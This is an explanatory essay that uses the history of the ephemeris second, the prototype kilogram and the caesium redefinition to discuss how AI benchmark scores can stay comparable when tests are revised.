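# Keeping AI capability benchmarks comparable over time: lessons from the ephemeris second

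## What does it mean for a measurement standard to drift?

A measurement standard is a reference that people agree to measure other things against, so that results from different places and years can be compared. The second, the metre and the kilogram depend on such references, and metrologists (scientists who study measurement) have had to replace every one of them. Between 1952 and 1967, astronomers and physicists changed the basis of the second from the Earth's rotation to its orbit, and then to the caesium atom, with older measurements remaining usable after each change. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures is the treaty organisation near Paris that works to keep measurement uniform worldwide. Its *second* recounts that the Earth's rotation had turned out to be irregular, and that an atom could later supply the unit far more accurately than the orbit.

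People who test artificial intelligence face what looks like a similar problem. An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models, and many readers judge how fast AI is improving by comparing this year's scores with those from several years ago. But the tests change over that time. Maintainers correct faulty answers, questions leak into the data companies use to train their models, and when models can solve nearly every task, somebody writes a harder test.

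### Quantity, unit, definition, realization

Suppose a kettle takes 180 seconds to boil. The time the water takes is the quantity, and it would be the same if nobody measured it. The second is the unit, a particular duration used as the reference, and 180 is the ratio of the quantity to the unit. BIPM's *Le Système international d'unités* (2019), the official handbook of units, treats measured values in general as a number multiplied by a unit. In its example, changing the unit from metres per second to kilometres per hour changes the number from 25 to 90 but leaves the speed the same.

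The definition of the second fixes how long a second is. Since 1967 that has been 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a certain transition in the caesium-133 atom. A realization is a physical procedure that produces the defined unit with some uncertainty. Caesium clocks in national laboratories do this, and a phone gets its time from them through several intermediate steps.

If the cook switches to an old timer that runs 5% slow, the same boil is timed at 171 seconds, and a cook who trusts the timer will conclude that the kettle has improved. This is drift, a change in the reference itself, or in how people apply it, that looks like a change in the thing measured. The cook can easily find the mistake by checking the timer against the phone, which is a better clock, but drift is harder to detect when there is no better clock.

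When a unit is defined as a property of a particular object, its definition and its realization coincide. BIPM calls that arrangement simple and clear, but the object can be lost, damaged or changed. With a more abstract definition, laboratories can realize the unit independently and adopt better methods without changing the definition. The definition of the second is a partial exception because it names one transition in one kind of atom, which ties the best clocks to that atom more closely than a constant like the speed of light would.

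The present kilogram shows how a unit's definition can be exact while the kilograms produced from it differ slightly. Since 2019 its definition has been based on an exact value for the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics. Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2026), in *Key comparison of kilogram realizations*, compared the kilograms that ten institutes had produced from that definition, some with electromechanical balances and some by working out the mass of very pure silicon spheres. The results ranged from 40 micrograms below the reference value (Switzerland) to 20 above it (Canada), about the spread expected from the institutes' own uncertainties of roughly 12 to 54 micrograms. One steel weight from the Chinese institute disagreed by 195 micrograms with the platinum-iridium weight that came with it. Nobody found the reason, and the organisers and the institute agreed to exclude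 the steel weight.

### Units and scales

A second is a unit of duration. A time scale counts seconds from an agreed origin, so it can also give dates. Two scales can share a unit and still date every event differently. GPS time, for example, is 19 seconds behind International Atomic Time, although both count the same second. Temperature scales work the same way. A degree Celsius is the same size as a kelvin, so a rise of ten degrees Celsius is also a rise of ten kelvins, but the readings differ by 273.15 because the two scales place zero at different temperatures.

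If a scale's origin is wrong, every reading is off by the same amount, and a single subtraction corrects it. An error in the unit grows with the interval being measured, so a clock whose seconds are too long by one part in a million falls about 32 seconds behind in a year. When a test changes and everyone's score moves, it matters a good deal whether the origin changed, the unit changed, or something more complicated happened.

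### The kilogram that could not change

From 1889 until 20 May 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a single object. BIPM's *International Prototype of the Kilogram (IPK)* describes a cylinder about 39 millimetres high and wide, made of 90% platinum and 10% iridium, with six official copies. NIST's *Kilogram* points out that the prototype's mass was always exactly one kilogram, even if it gained or lost material. Any change in the prototype could only show up as a change in the measured mass of everything else.

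In *The SI unit of mass*, Davis (2003) reviewed a century of comparisons made at BIPM. Six of seven closely guarded cylinders (the six official copies and one for special use) had become heavier relative to the prototype kilogram, most of them by about 50 micrograms, or 50 parts in a billion, in 100 years. Of the 27 other cylinders in the 1988–1992 round of weighings, 22 had also gained mass relative to it.

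Which object had changed? A balance cannot settle this, because it yields only the difference between two masses. If $m_c$ is the mass of a copy and $m_K$ that of the prototype, the century of weighings comes down to

$$\Delta m_c - \Delta m_K = +50\ \text{micrograms}.$$

The copy may have gained 50 while the prototype stayed the same, the prototype may have lost 50 while the copy stayed the same, or both may have gained, the copy 150 and the prototype 100. The weighings fit all of these equally well. More copies do not help, since each adds one equation and one unknown, so six copies give six differences among seven masses. The old definition picked out one solution by convention, setting $\Delta m_K$ to zero without anyone having measured it.

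The copies' agreement is weak evidence that the prototype is the one that changed, because they all have the same alloy, the same safe and much the same treatment. Li (2014), in *The Improvement of Joule Balance NIM-1*, used the similarity to argue against the official convention, saying that if the copies drift, it is unreasonable to suppose that an object of the same material in the same conditions never changed in a century. That seems right, though it doesn't establish the size of the change. NIST thinks it most likely that the copies gained mass and the prototype lost it. Davis was more reserved. No one had proposed a plausible mechanism for either change, so "one is left in doubt", and all the cylinders might be drifting together, which weighing them against each other could not reveal.

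When BIPM took the prototype out again in 2014, the copies had moved by only 1 microgram on average since the previous round, compared with about 10 if the old trend had continued. The same weighings showed that the working standards BIPM uses for everyday calibrations had worn, so the kilogram it was passing on to other countries was 35 micrograms away from the prototype. *A summary of the Planck constant measurements using a watt balance* (2015) describes the effect in the United States, which had shifted its national mass scale by 45 micrograms per kilogram in 2010 to agree with BIPM. The later correction to BIPM's certificates largely cancelled that shift. In effect, the Americans had adjusted a mostly sound scale to match a drifting one. In this case, at least, metrologists could tell what had moved, because the prototype ranked above the working standards and they could go back to it.

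In 2019 metrologists replaced the prototype with a different kind of reference, the Planck constant, and fixed its value so that the new kilogram equaled the prototype's mass to within about 10 micrograms. Moving a unit to a new reference while choosing its value to match the old one is re-anchoring, and the second was re-anchored too. Experiments can now measure the prototype's mass. CCM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026), from the international committee for mass, puts it 12 micrograms below one kilogram with a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms, which is no detectable change. The older question of whether the prototype drifted in earlier years remains open, because an outside reference can't be used to measure drift from before anyone used it, and nobody in 1889 could compare the prototype with the Planck constant.

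### What goes into a benchmark score

A benchmark has more parts than a metal cylinder, and most of them can change. In a test of 100 programming problems, the problems are the tasks. Each task has a reference answer, or a set of checks that a correct program passes, and a grader (a script, a person or another AI model) that decides whether a submission counts. The harness is the software, prompts, tools and limits under which the model runs. It determines, among other things, how many attempts the model gets and how much of its earlier work it can still access. The model version can also change, since a company may sell successive models under one product name. The reported score depends on all of these parts.

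Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, make this point about agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. A small difference in the harness can change one step, which changes what the model sees next and so the rest of the run. They conclude that a comparison of models holds only under the declared setup. Metrologists have a similar rule for much simpler objects. BIPM notes that giving the length of a steel rod accurately may require stating its temperature.

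Suppose a model scores 60% on the invented test in January and 66% in June. Between those dates, the maintainers found six problems whose reference answers were wrong. The model had solved all six, but the old grader had marked its answers incorrect. The maintainers corrected the reference answers and regraded the same January submissions, which raised the score by six points without any change to the model or its output.

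Other changes to the benchmark could also have produced a score of 66%. If the maintainers had removed nine defective problems that the model had failed, it would have scored 60 out of 91, which rounds to 66%. If they had doubled the time limit, the same model might have finished six more problems. A reader who has only the two percentages can't tell what caused the difference, just as the people weighing the prototype couldn't. Comparing scores from different versions of the benchmark can also reverse a ranking. If a rival model scored 63% in January and nobody graded it again, it now appears to be three points behind, although the six corrected answers might have raised its score to 69%.

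A percentage score doesn't show any of this. It is a ratio of two counts, tasks solved to tasks set. BIPM assigns such ratios the "unit one" and says that they especially need a clear description of what the number refers to. Reports of benchmark scores often omit this description.

### Three kinds of comparability

"Comparable" can mean several things, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one. The scores below are invented.

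| Model | Original test | Revised version | A different test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 46% | 12% |
| B | 50% | 56% | 15% |
| C | 60% | 66% | 71% |

Scores in the same column can be compared directly if the models faced the same tasks, grader and conditions. Zhu and colleagues add that the scores must also be for the same kind of system. A model run in a standard harness is not comparable to a complete agent whose makers tuned every part of it, even if both took the same benchmark.

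Scores on the original test can be converted to scores on the revised version. All three models gained six points, so a model that scored 52% on the original test would probably get about 58% on the revision. Finding such a rule is called linking, and A, B and C serve as anchor models, which are fixed models run on both versions. Zhu and colleagues recommend this for benchmark revisions. If the shifts are roughly uniform and the rankings stable, they would let maintainers present the versions as a "linked but versioned series" with the evidence attached. Otherwise, they would treat the versions as separate regimes. Their position paper gives no numerical threshold for uniformity. Three anchor models, as in the table, would be weak evidence for any conversion rule.

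The last column preserves only the ranking. C still beats B and B still beats A, so both tests identify the same best model. But the gap between B and C is now 56 points instead of ten, and the gap between A and B is three instead of ten. For the model that scored 52% on the original test, one could predict only a score between 15% and 71%. Agreement on ranking is useful, but it cannot support a claim about how much models have improved.

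Claims about AI progress over several years need scores that are directly comparable or can be soundly converted, and tests seldom last long enough for direct comparison. The question is whether maintainers can replace a benchmark and keep its old scores usable, as metrologists twice replaced the basis of the second and kept the old measurements of time. No published work seems to make this comparison, and neither metrologists nor benchmark designers have vouched for it. It may well fail in places, because a duration exists whether or not anyone has a clock, while it is much less clear that an AI model has a capability of some definite size apart from the tests people give it.

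## How did astronomers define a second that the Earth's rotation could not change?

Until 1956 the official second was 1/86,400 of a mean solar day, the average interval from one noon to the next. Observatories found the time by watching stars pass overhead, converted it to solar time with a formula and corrected their clocks to match. The resulting time scale, Universal Time (UT), measures how far the Earth has turned, so if the Earth's rotation slows, every second gets longer.

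Astronomers had long suspected that the Earth's rotation was changing. The Yale astronomer Dirk Brouwer, in *The Accurate Measurement of Time*, quotes a 1906 passage by Simon Newcomb, whose tables of the Sun were used in the main national almanacs. Newcomb thought the rotation was probably slowing, but by too little to have changed the length of a day by a thousandth of a second.

Changes that small still add up. Around 1950, astronomers estimated that the day was lengthening by 0.00164 seconds per century. Over a century, the average day would be 0.00082 seconds longer than the day at the start, which adds up to 30 seconds over 36,525 days. The total grows with the square of the time, so over twenty centuries it exceeds three hours, enough to change which part of the world sees a solar eclipse.

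### How the drift came to light

Old eclipses gave the first hint that the Earth's rotation was slowing. In 1693, by Brouwer's account, Edmond Halley compared eclipses recorded in Ptolemy's *Almagest* and by ninth-century Arab astronomers with recent observations, and found that the Moon seemed to have sped up. Mathematicians looked for the cause in the Moon's orbit. In 1787 Laplace seemed to have explained it by a gradual change in the shape of the Earth's orbit, but in 1853 John Couch Adams discovered that a mistake had doubled the predicted effect. The unexplained part eventually pointed to the tides, which drag on the turning Earth, mostly in shallow seas. In 1906 Philip Cowell found that the Sun also seemed to be speeding up, as it would if the Earth's rotation was slowing.

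The Moon also moved irregularly, running ahead of its predicted place for decades and then falling behind. Tidal friction could not explain this, since it never speeds the Earth up. Newcomb suggested in 1870 that the Earth's rotation itself might be irregular, but warned that astronomers still had to rule out any overlooked gravitational pull on the Moon and find matching irregularities in other bodies. Ernest Brown's lunar tables, which almanacs began using in 1923, largely ruled out an overlooked pull.

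Suppose that the Earth has fallen ten seconds behind. When a clock set by the Earth's rotation shows the time of a prediction, the Moon and every other body have been moving for ten seconds longer than the clock shows. The Moon will be about 5.5 arcseconds ahead of its predicted place, Mercury 1.7 and the Sun 0.4. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) The angles differ because the bodies move at different speeds, but the errors match because each equals ten seconds of motion. An error in the theory of the Moon would put only the Moon out of place.

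In *On the secular accelerations and the fluctuations of the longitudes* (1927), the Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter tested this with a ratio called Q. It compares how far the Sun and planets deviated from their predicted positions with how far they would have appeared to deviate if a faulty clock caused all of the Moon's deviation. If the clock is the whole explanation, Q is 1. De Sitter got 1.25, and the British astronomer Harold Spencer Jones got 1.19 from much the same data in 1932. So the bodies did deviate together, but the Sun and planets deviated about a fifth more than a faulty clock would explain. De Sitter proposed sudden, very large changes in tidal friction to account for the excess.

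Spencer Jones (1939), in *The Rotation of the Earth, and the Secular Accelerations of the Sun*, called that explanation artificial and went back to the observations. Most of the solar data were right ascensions, the Sun's east–west coordinate, which observers measured by timing its passage through the telescope. The results varied with the observer and the method: some listened to the clock's beats while watching, others tapped a key, and later ones followed the Sun with a moving wire. Declinations, the north–south coordinate, were less open to such errors, and usable ones went back to 1750. Using only declinations for the Sun, along with transits of Mercury since 1677 and more recent observations of Venus, he found Q to be 1.025, with a probable error of 0.033, meaning that the true error was as likely as not to exceed 0.033.

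Dropping data that disagree is risky, but Spencer Jones had a reason, independent of the answer, to distrust the right ascensions. When he put them back in, Q rose only to 1.062, less than two probable errors from 1.

Spencer Jones then set Q to exactly 1 and calculated the deviation of the Moon that each set of observations implied. The table gives some of the results in arcseconds.

| Observations | Implied deviation of the Moon | Observed deviation of the Moon |
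|---|---|---|
| Mercury, November 1789 | +14.3 | +14.7 |
| Sun, about 1790 | +14.7 | +14.5 |
| Sun, about 1820 | +1.2 | +10.3 |
| Mercury, November 1894 | −14.2 | −15.3 |
| Sun, about 1897 | −16.1 | −15.9 |

The solar figure for 1820 fits poorly, as do some other early observations. Some of the agreement also comes from the fitting, because Spencer Jones allowed each series its own starting offset and rate. But the Moon's position swung by about 30 arcseconds over a century, with corresponding swings for the Sun and Mercury, which is hard to explain unless the Earth's rotation, the clock used to time the observations, was irregular.

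Astronomers had evidence that the people weighing the kilogram lacked, because gravitational theory predicts where each planet should be, while no theory predicted what each cylinder should weigh. Looking back in the late 1950s, Clemence, in *Ephemeris Time*, listed the orbits of the Earth, the Moon, Mercury, Venus and Jupiter's large satellites as consistent with one another and inconsistent with the Earth's rotation. The comparison assumes only that the equations of motion are right, so it doesn't require a perfect clock. A sceptic could still say that the Earth turns evenly and the orbital motions all speed up and slow down together, but would need a new law of physics to explain why.

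The irregular changes were small. Brouwer calculated that in 1870 the Earth was gaining about 1.6 seconds a year compared with its average rate at the time, and that in 1900 it was losing 0.6. The smaller change is one part in 50 million. The best pendulum clocks kept time to about one part in 30 million, so they could hardly have settled the matter, though by 1937 they were good enough for Nicolas Stoyko in Paris to detect a seasonal variation of several hundredths of a second. The steady slowing was harder to measure. Brouwer (1952), in *A Study of the Changes in the Rate of Rotation*, revised it to 0.00135 seconds per century, plus or minus 0.00038, and attributed most of the uncertainty to random changes in the rotation, which accumulate into what looks like a trend.

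### Clemence's proposal

Gerald Clemence worked on the almanac at the US Naval Observatory. In 1948 he proposed a way to get a uniform time out of these observations, starting from the formula that Newcomb had published in 1895 for the Sun's mean longitude:

$$L = 279^\circ 41' 48.04'' + 129{,}602{,}768.13''\,T + 1.089''\,T^2$$

The mean longitude L is how far the Sun has gone around its yearly path, ignoring the small changes of speed within each year. T is the time in centuries of 36,525 days, counted from noon at Greenwich on 31 December 1899, which astronomers write as 1900 January 0. The first number is the Sun's position at that moment, the second is its speed, and the third allows for a very slight gain in speed.

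Newcomb's days were mean solar days. When Spencer Jones put UT into the formula, he found that the real Sun was ahead of the calculated one by

$$\Delta L = 1.00'' + 2.97''\,T + 1.23''\,T^2 + 0.0748\,B,$$

where B is the irregular deviation of the Moon in arcseconds. The obvious thing to do was to add this to Newcomb's formula, which would change the speed to 129,602,771.10 arcseconds per century and the last coefficient to 2.32. The tables would then agree with the sky. Time would be as uneven as before, though, and the formula would contain a term that nobody could predict.

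Clemence proposed keeping the numbers in Newcomb's formula for the Sun's mean longitude but redefining its time variable, T. An astronomer would observe the longitude, put it into the formula and solve for T. The result is ephemeris time (ET), a name Brouwer suggested. An ephemeris is a table of predicted positions, and ET is the time at which the Sun's predicted position matches its observed one.

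The conversion from UT follows from the fact that both versions of the formula describe the same Sun at the same instant. Newcomb's formula with ET in it must give the same longitude as the corrected formula with UT in it. The two times differ by well under a minute in the modern period, so the gap between them is simply the correction ΔL divided by the Sun's speed. At 129,602,768.13 arcseconds in 3,155,760,000 seconds, the Sun takes 24.349 seconds to move one arcsecond. Multiplying each term of ΔL by that figure gives

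$$\Delta T = \text{ET} - \text{UT} = 24.349 + 72.318\,T + 29.950\,T^2 + 1.821\,B \ \text{seconds}.$$

In the middle of 1900, T was almost zero and B was −15.9 arcseconds, so UT was about 4 seconds ahead of ET. Brouwer later presented a table of such differences at an astronomers' meeting in Dublin. The minutes, Bureau International de l'Heure's *International Commission of Time (31) at the Ninth General Assembly* (1955), show UT 29.31 seconds behind ET in 1950, so the Earth's rotation had lost about 33 seconds relative to ET in half a century.

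Under this definition, astronomers can no longer find the Sun ahead of or behind Newcomb's tables. Clemence wrote that "it is now meaningless to speak of an error" in the Sun's tabulated mean longitude. The prototype kilogram's mass was likewise one kilogram by definition. The difference is that astronomers could still detect a disturbance to the Earth's orbit by observing the other planets, because every other body would seem to go off course together, just as when the rotating Earth was the clock.

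Defining time by an orbit takes two numbers, a starting angle and a speed, and astronomers used Newcomb's. According to the web history *Time Scales*, the directors of the main almanacs had agreed in 1896 to use his expressions from 1901, so half a century of published predictions already rested on them. Clemence pointed out that any two numbers would have done and said that astronomers took Newcomb's because there was no reason to prefer others, but keeping them had practical advantages. Donald Sadler explained in *Ephemeris Time*, a 1954 article for other astronomers, that the almanac's figures for the Sun and inner planets would continue without a break, and only the kind of time at the head of the column would change. The rate of ET also matched that of solar time, as nearly as possible, over the period of the observations Newcomb had used, so the new second was close to an average of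 the old ones.

Older observations stayed usable too. Brouwer's table goes back to 1850, so astronomers can convert a UT time from 1870 to the new scale by subtracting 1.88 seconds. Nobody had to give up UT, which navigators and the public still needed, and Clemence meant the new time only for scientists. The drawback was that the ephemeris second was already about two parts in 100 million shorter than the mean solar second of 1950, a mismatch that later led to leap seconds.

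### Where 31,556,925.9747 comes from

Newcomb's formula also yields the length of the year in seconds. A full circle is 360 × 60 × 60 = 1,296,000 arcseconds, and a century of 36,525 days contains 36,525 × 86,400 = 3,155,760,000 seconds. At Newcomb's speed, the Sun completes the circle in

$$\frac{1{,}296{,}000 \times 3{,}155{,}760{,}000}{129{,}602{,}768.13} = 31{,}556{,}925.9747 \ \text{seconds}.$$

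The second is therefore 1/31,556,925.9747 of that year. The twelve digits come from dividing exact numbers by a coefficient that Newcomb gave to two decimal places, not from measuring a year that precisely. Changing the coefficient's last digit by one would change the year by 0.0024 seconds.

The year in question is the tropical year, the time the Sun takes to go from one March equinox to the next, and its length changes. Because of the term 1.089″T², the Sun's mean speed, in arcseconds per century, rises by 2.178 each century, which shortens the tropical year by 0.53 seconds. A second defined as a fraction of "the year" would therefore shrink by about 1.7 parts in 100 million per century. This definition would have removed the irregular changes, but its steady drift would have been nearly as large as that of the day, which tidal slowing lengthens by about 1.9 parts in 100 million per century.

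Astronomers based the second on the tropical year for a single instant, 1900 January 0 at 12 hours ET. This is the time the Sun would have needed for a full circuit if it had kept the mean speed it had at that instant, rather than the length of any actual year. A speedometer similarly shows kilometres per hour without an hour's drive. Because the quantity belongs to one past moment, it cannot change afterwards, but nobody can go back and measure it.

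### Six years of revisions

The official wording took several attempts, and histories often simplify the sequence.

| Year | Body | Basis of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Conference on astronomical constants, Paris | Sidereal year at 1900.0 |
| 1952 | International Astronomical Union, Rome | Sidereal year at 1900.0, with the ΔT formula |
| 1954 | General Conference on Weights and Measures | 1/31,556,925.975 of the tropical year at 1900.0 |
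| 1955 | International Astronomical Union, Dublin | The same fraction, with a more exact figure in a footnote |
| 1956 | International Committee for Weights and Measures | 1/31,556,925.9747 of the tropical year, as it stood at noon ET on 1900 January 0 |
| 1960 | General Conference on Weights and Measures | Ratification of the 1956 wording |

The sidereal year is the Sun's circuit measured against the stars. It is about 20 minutes longer than the tropical year because the equinox moves about 50 arcseconds a year in the opposite direction to the Sun. André Danjon, the director of the Paris time bureau, told the Dublin meeting that Spencer Jones and Clemence had originally proposed the sidereal year because its length hardly varies. While preparing the proposal for the 1954 General Conference, the three of them noticed that the tropical year would be better because it follows directly from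 Newcomb's formula. Sadler pointed out that calculating the sidereal year also requires knowing how fast the equinox moves. The variation in the tropical year no longer mattered once the definition named a particular date.

The General Conference accepted the change on condition that the astronomers agreed to it, and authorized its committee to define the unit. Sadler then asked in Dublin whether the number 31,556,925.975 was exact. Danjon replied that the exact value ended in .97474, but that the error was only 0.026 seconds per century and physicists would supply a physical definition within a hundred years, which they did in twelve. The rounding error was less than one part in 100 billion, far below what any clock of the time could detect. Even so, the committee's definition the following year, in CIPM (1956), included the extra digit, and CGPM (1960) ratified it unchanged.

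Accounts of the period commonly say that the astronomers adopted the tropical-year definition in Rome in 1952. McCarthy, in *Evolution of Time Scales*, for one, gives Newcomb's formula and says that the Union adopted "this definition" there. The Rome resolution, which Sadler reprinted in full, says that "the unit adopted should be the sidereal year at 1900.0", and Danjon's account in Dublin agrees. The confusion probably goes back to the preamble of the 1956 resolution, where CIPM attributed to Rome the fraction

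$$\frac{12{,}960{,}276{,}813}{408{,}986{,}496} \times 10^{-9}$$

of the tropical year. This is Newcomb's coefficient divided by the arcseconds in a circle and the seconds in a century. In fairness to CIPM, the Rome resolution also stated that the ΔT formula defined the second, and Newcomb's speed is built into that formula. So the attribution is wrong about the wording but right about the length, which Newcomb's coefficient had fixed all along.

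A time scale also needs an origin, which the astronomers set separately. McCarthy notes that in 1958 the Union defined the instant when the Sun's mean longitude was 279°41′48.04″, the first number in Newcomb's formula, as exactly 12 hours ET on 1900 January 0.

### A precise unit that was hard to reach

Sadler thought that a standard unit needed to be constant and accessible. The new second varied much less than the old one but was much harder to access. In Dublin, Clemence presented the meeting with a choice between a fraction of the mean day, which was variable but accessible to measurement, and a fraction of the tropical year, which was precise but difficult to access.

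The physicists at the meeting were uneasy about the new definition. Barrell, a British metrologist, called it perfectly satisfactory but said that nobody could compare a standard with it. Louis Essen, also British, could already compare atomic standards with one another to one part in a billion, and he reported on a working caesium clock at the same meeting. Danjon answered that the old definition fixed the second only to about one part in ten million. He said that physicists had been able to express the metre in wavelengths of light for fifty years, yet the metal bar was still the standard. He thought they should first define the unit precisely and then look for a physical standard to match it.

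That order of work let physicists ask how many oscillations of an atom made up a second and expect one answer. With the mean solar second, the answer would have changed each year. But they still needed to use the new second in their laboratories, so the meeting appointed Danjon, Essen, Clemence, Brouwer and two others to write instructions for them.

According to the Bureau International de l'Heure, the procedure they brought back two days later was as follows. A laboratory measures the frequency of its oscillator against radio time signals, which give UT. It applies the corrections that observatories later publish for those signals. Then it waits for the astronomers' yearly values of ΔT, works out how fast ΔT was changing at the time of the measurement, and calculates

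$$\nu_{\text{ET}} = \nu_{\text{UT}}\,(1 - 3.1689 \times 10^{-8}\, D),$$

where D is the change in ΔT in seconds per year and the small number is one divided by the seconds in a year. In the late 1940s D was about 0.6. An oscillator that seemed to run at exactly 1,000,000 hertz by the turning Earth was then really running at about 999,999.98 hertz. The arithmetic is easy, but the values of ΔT took two or three years to appear. The last step in the instructions offered a way out: once someone had calibrated an atomic standard against the ephemeris second, it could supply the second at once.

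### Reading the time from the Moon

The definition refers to the Sun, but astronomers took the time from the Moon because it moves over thirteen times as fast against the stars. The Moon moves about 0.55 arcseconds in a second of time, and the Sun about 0.04. Brouwer estimated that a year of observations fixed the Moon's average deviation to within 0.05 arcseconds, or about 0.1 seconds of time. The same error in the Sun's position would correspond to 1.2 seconds. The Moon is also easy to place among the stars, because it regularly passes in front of them and an observer can note when a star disappears.

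An observer timed in UT when the Moon passed in front of a star, and used the star's position to work out the Moon's. A lunar ephemeris gave the ET at which the Moon should have been there, and subtracting the observed UT from this ET gave ΔT. For this purpose the almanac offices had published new tables for 1952 to 1959, calculated directly from Brown's theory. In the terms used for the kilogram, astronomers defined the second by the Sun's motion and realized it by observing the Moon's.

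Much of the delay came from collecting and averaging many such observations. Observatories also had to correct their UT for the wandering of the poles and for seasonal changes in the rotation, and in 1955 the final corrections took several years. Finding an oscillator's frequency required the rate of change of ΔT, which astronomers got by comparing neighbouring years. William Markowitz of the US Naval Observatory had developed a camera that photographed the Moon and the surrounding stars together, and the Dublin committee hoped that it would give quicker and more accurate results.

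Using the Moon to measure time also required an assumption about how much the tides slow its orbit. As the tides slow the Earth's rotation, they also push the Moon into a wider and slower orbit. When timed by the Earth's rotation, the Moon appears to speed up, but the real slowing of its orbit cancels part of this effect. If the Earth's slowing were the only cause, the Sun's apparent acceleration of 1.23″T² would imply about 16.4″T² for the Moon. Astronomers instead used 5.22″T², a value from ancient eclipses. If that value was wrong, time read from the Moon would gradually drift from time defined by the Sun. Sadler acknowledged the risk but expected no serious trouble for several centuries. The lunar tables were also revised, and McCarthy recounts that astronomers came to distinguish ET0, ET1 and ET2 by the lunar ephemeris used, although the definition of the second was the same for all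 three.

While the Moon served as the working clock, astronomers could not use that clock to detect an unexpected trend in the Moon's motion, because the trend would have become part of the time scale. *The Secular Acceleration of the Moon* reports a later comparison with atomic clocks. The times at which stars disappeared behind the Moon between 1955 and 1969 showed an acceleration of −15″T², with an uncertainty of 2, beyond the tidal and gravitational effects already in the tables. Over fourteen years, this adds up to about 0.3 arcseconds, which the Moon covers in about half a second. Fourteen years is a short time for measuring a term that grows with the square of time, so the size of the effect was less certain than the stated uncertainty suggests.

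## How was the ephemeris second transferred to the caesium atom?

At the Dublin meeting of 1955, Louis Essen reported that the caesium clock he and Jack Parry had built at Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) ran at 9,192,631,830 cycles per second. The present definition of the second uses 9,192,631,770 cycles. The numbers differ because Essen had counted the cycles over a second of a different length. He and his colleagues in Washington needed three years of Moon photographs to find the number for the ephemeris second.

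### Essen's clock and its second

A caesium-133 atom can switch between two states of slightly different energy when it is exposed to microwaves of the right frequency. *Of time and the atom*, a 1965 article by Hudson of the US National Bureau of Standards, explains how a clock uses this. A magnet steers a beam of atoms down a long tube, where they pass through microwaves from an oscillator. A second magnet then focuses the atoms that have switched onto a detector at the far end and spreads out the rest, so that few of those reach it. Many atoms switch when the frequency is right, so the operator tunes the oscillator until the detector's signal is strongest.

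Lombardi (2017), in *A Historical Review of U.S. Contributions to the Atomic Redefinition*, describes an atomic clock that preceded Essen and Parry's, an ammonia clock that Harold Lyons ran at the Bureau of Standards in 1948. Its best accuracy was about 2 parts in 100 million, roughly the amount by which the mean solar second already differed from the ephemeris second. Lyons's group then began a caesium clock, but the Bureau interrupted the work in 1953. Essen and Parry's caesium clock started on 3 June 1955. Johnston (2015), in *Atomic time was born 60 years ago today*, quotes Essen calling that day "the death of the astronomical second". Essen reports in *Report on the Precision of Atomic Standards of Frequency* that the clock could calibrate a quartz clock to 1 part in 10 billion, which is about one caesium cycle per second.

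A tuned oscillator always runs at the same frequency, but stating that frequency in cycles per second requires a second from another source. The Bureau International de l'Heure minutes of the Dublin meeting do not record which second Essen used. His 1968 article, also called *Time Scales*, explains that he and Parry chose the figure of 9,192,631,830 to match the second of UT2 at the time. UT2 is Universal Time corrected for the wandering of the poles and for the seasons, but it still follows the Earth's irregular changes of speed. The figure was therefore the number of caesium cycles in 1/86,400 of an average day in 1955.

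With Essen's value in it, the Dublin formula for converting a frequency to the ephemeris second becomes

$$\nu_E \approx 9{,}192{,}631{,}830 - 291\,D,$$

where D is the yearly change in ET minus UT, in seconds. Each 0.1 second a year in D moves the answer by about 29 cycles.

In September 1955 nobody knew D for that summer. The table that Brouwer showed in Dublin had a bracketed estimate for 1955, equivalent to about 0.57 seconds a year, which would have changed Essen's number to one ending in 664. Photographs of the Moon later gave 0.20 seconds a year for the middle of 1955, and a number ending in 772. Using the best estimate available in Dublin would therefore have caused an error of more than 100 cycles, even though the clock was accurate to one cycle.

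### Three years side by side

NPL and the US Naval Observatory began a joint programme that summer. Essen and Parry operated the caesium standard in Teddington, near London, while William Markowitz and R. G. Hall observed the Moon from Washington.

The Moon is far brighter than the stars around it and moves against them, so an exposure long enough to show the stars blurs the Moon. Markowitz's camera, described in *Variations in Rotation of the Earth*, solved this with a dark glass filter that dimmed the Moon's image. Tilting the filter during the exposure shifted the image just enough to hold the Moon still among the stars for 10 or 20 seconds. At one instant the filter was parallel to the pale glass through which the stars were photographed, and it did not shift the Moon's image. An electrical contact recorded that instant, and the photograph gave the Moon's position at that time.

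An assistant then measured the positions of the stars on the plate and of points every six degrees along the Moon's bright edge. A circle fitted to those points gave the Moon's centre. Markowitz and Hall corrected for the observatory's location on Earth and then used the lunar tables to get ET minus UT, as other observers did when the Moon hid a star. They averaged the results from about 20 nights in each half-year.

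The clock was on the other side of the Atlantic, so the two groups timed the same radio signals. Teddington measured the interval between two chosen signals in caesium cycles. Washington measured it in UT, using telescopes that photographed stars passing overhead. Comparing the two gave the caesium frequency in UT2 seconds for each month, and adding up the months gave a running atomic time, AT, and its difference from UT. Markowitz could then subtract one difference from the other:

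$$(\text{ET} - \text{UT}) - (\text{AT} - \text{UT}) = \text{ET} - \text{AT}.$$

UT drops out. The Earth's rotation connected the Moon to the atom, but it could change speed during the experiment without affecting the result.

Markowitz found that the Earth's rotation slowed steadily from September 1955 to January 1958, lengthening the day by 0.43 milliseconds a year. By the start of 1958, ET minus UT was growing by 0.58 seconds a year. A UT second then contained about 9,192,631,939 caesium cycles, 109 more than Essen had reported in 1955, so a physicist who trusted the UT second would have concluded that the caesium frequency had risen.

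Allen (2019), in *Absolute time accuracy pre-Cesium?*, a message to a mailing list about precise clocks, writes that when the result came out nobody was sure whether the Earth's rotation had changed or physicists had misunderstood their caesium standards. Allen describes a sudden shift in the rotation around the beginning of 1957. Markowitz, writing soon after the event, saw only gradual slowing until about the start of 1958, when the day quickly became about 0.3 milliseconds shorter. His telescopes in Washington and Florida both recorded that change, which amounted to 35 parts in 10 billion. Caesium standards of different construction agreed to about 3 parts in 10 billion when Essen and American engineers ran them side by side in March 1958. The Earth's rotation had almost certainly changed, because a faulty telescope or clock would have disagreed with the others.

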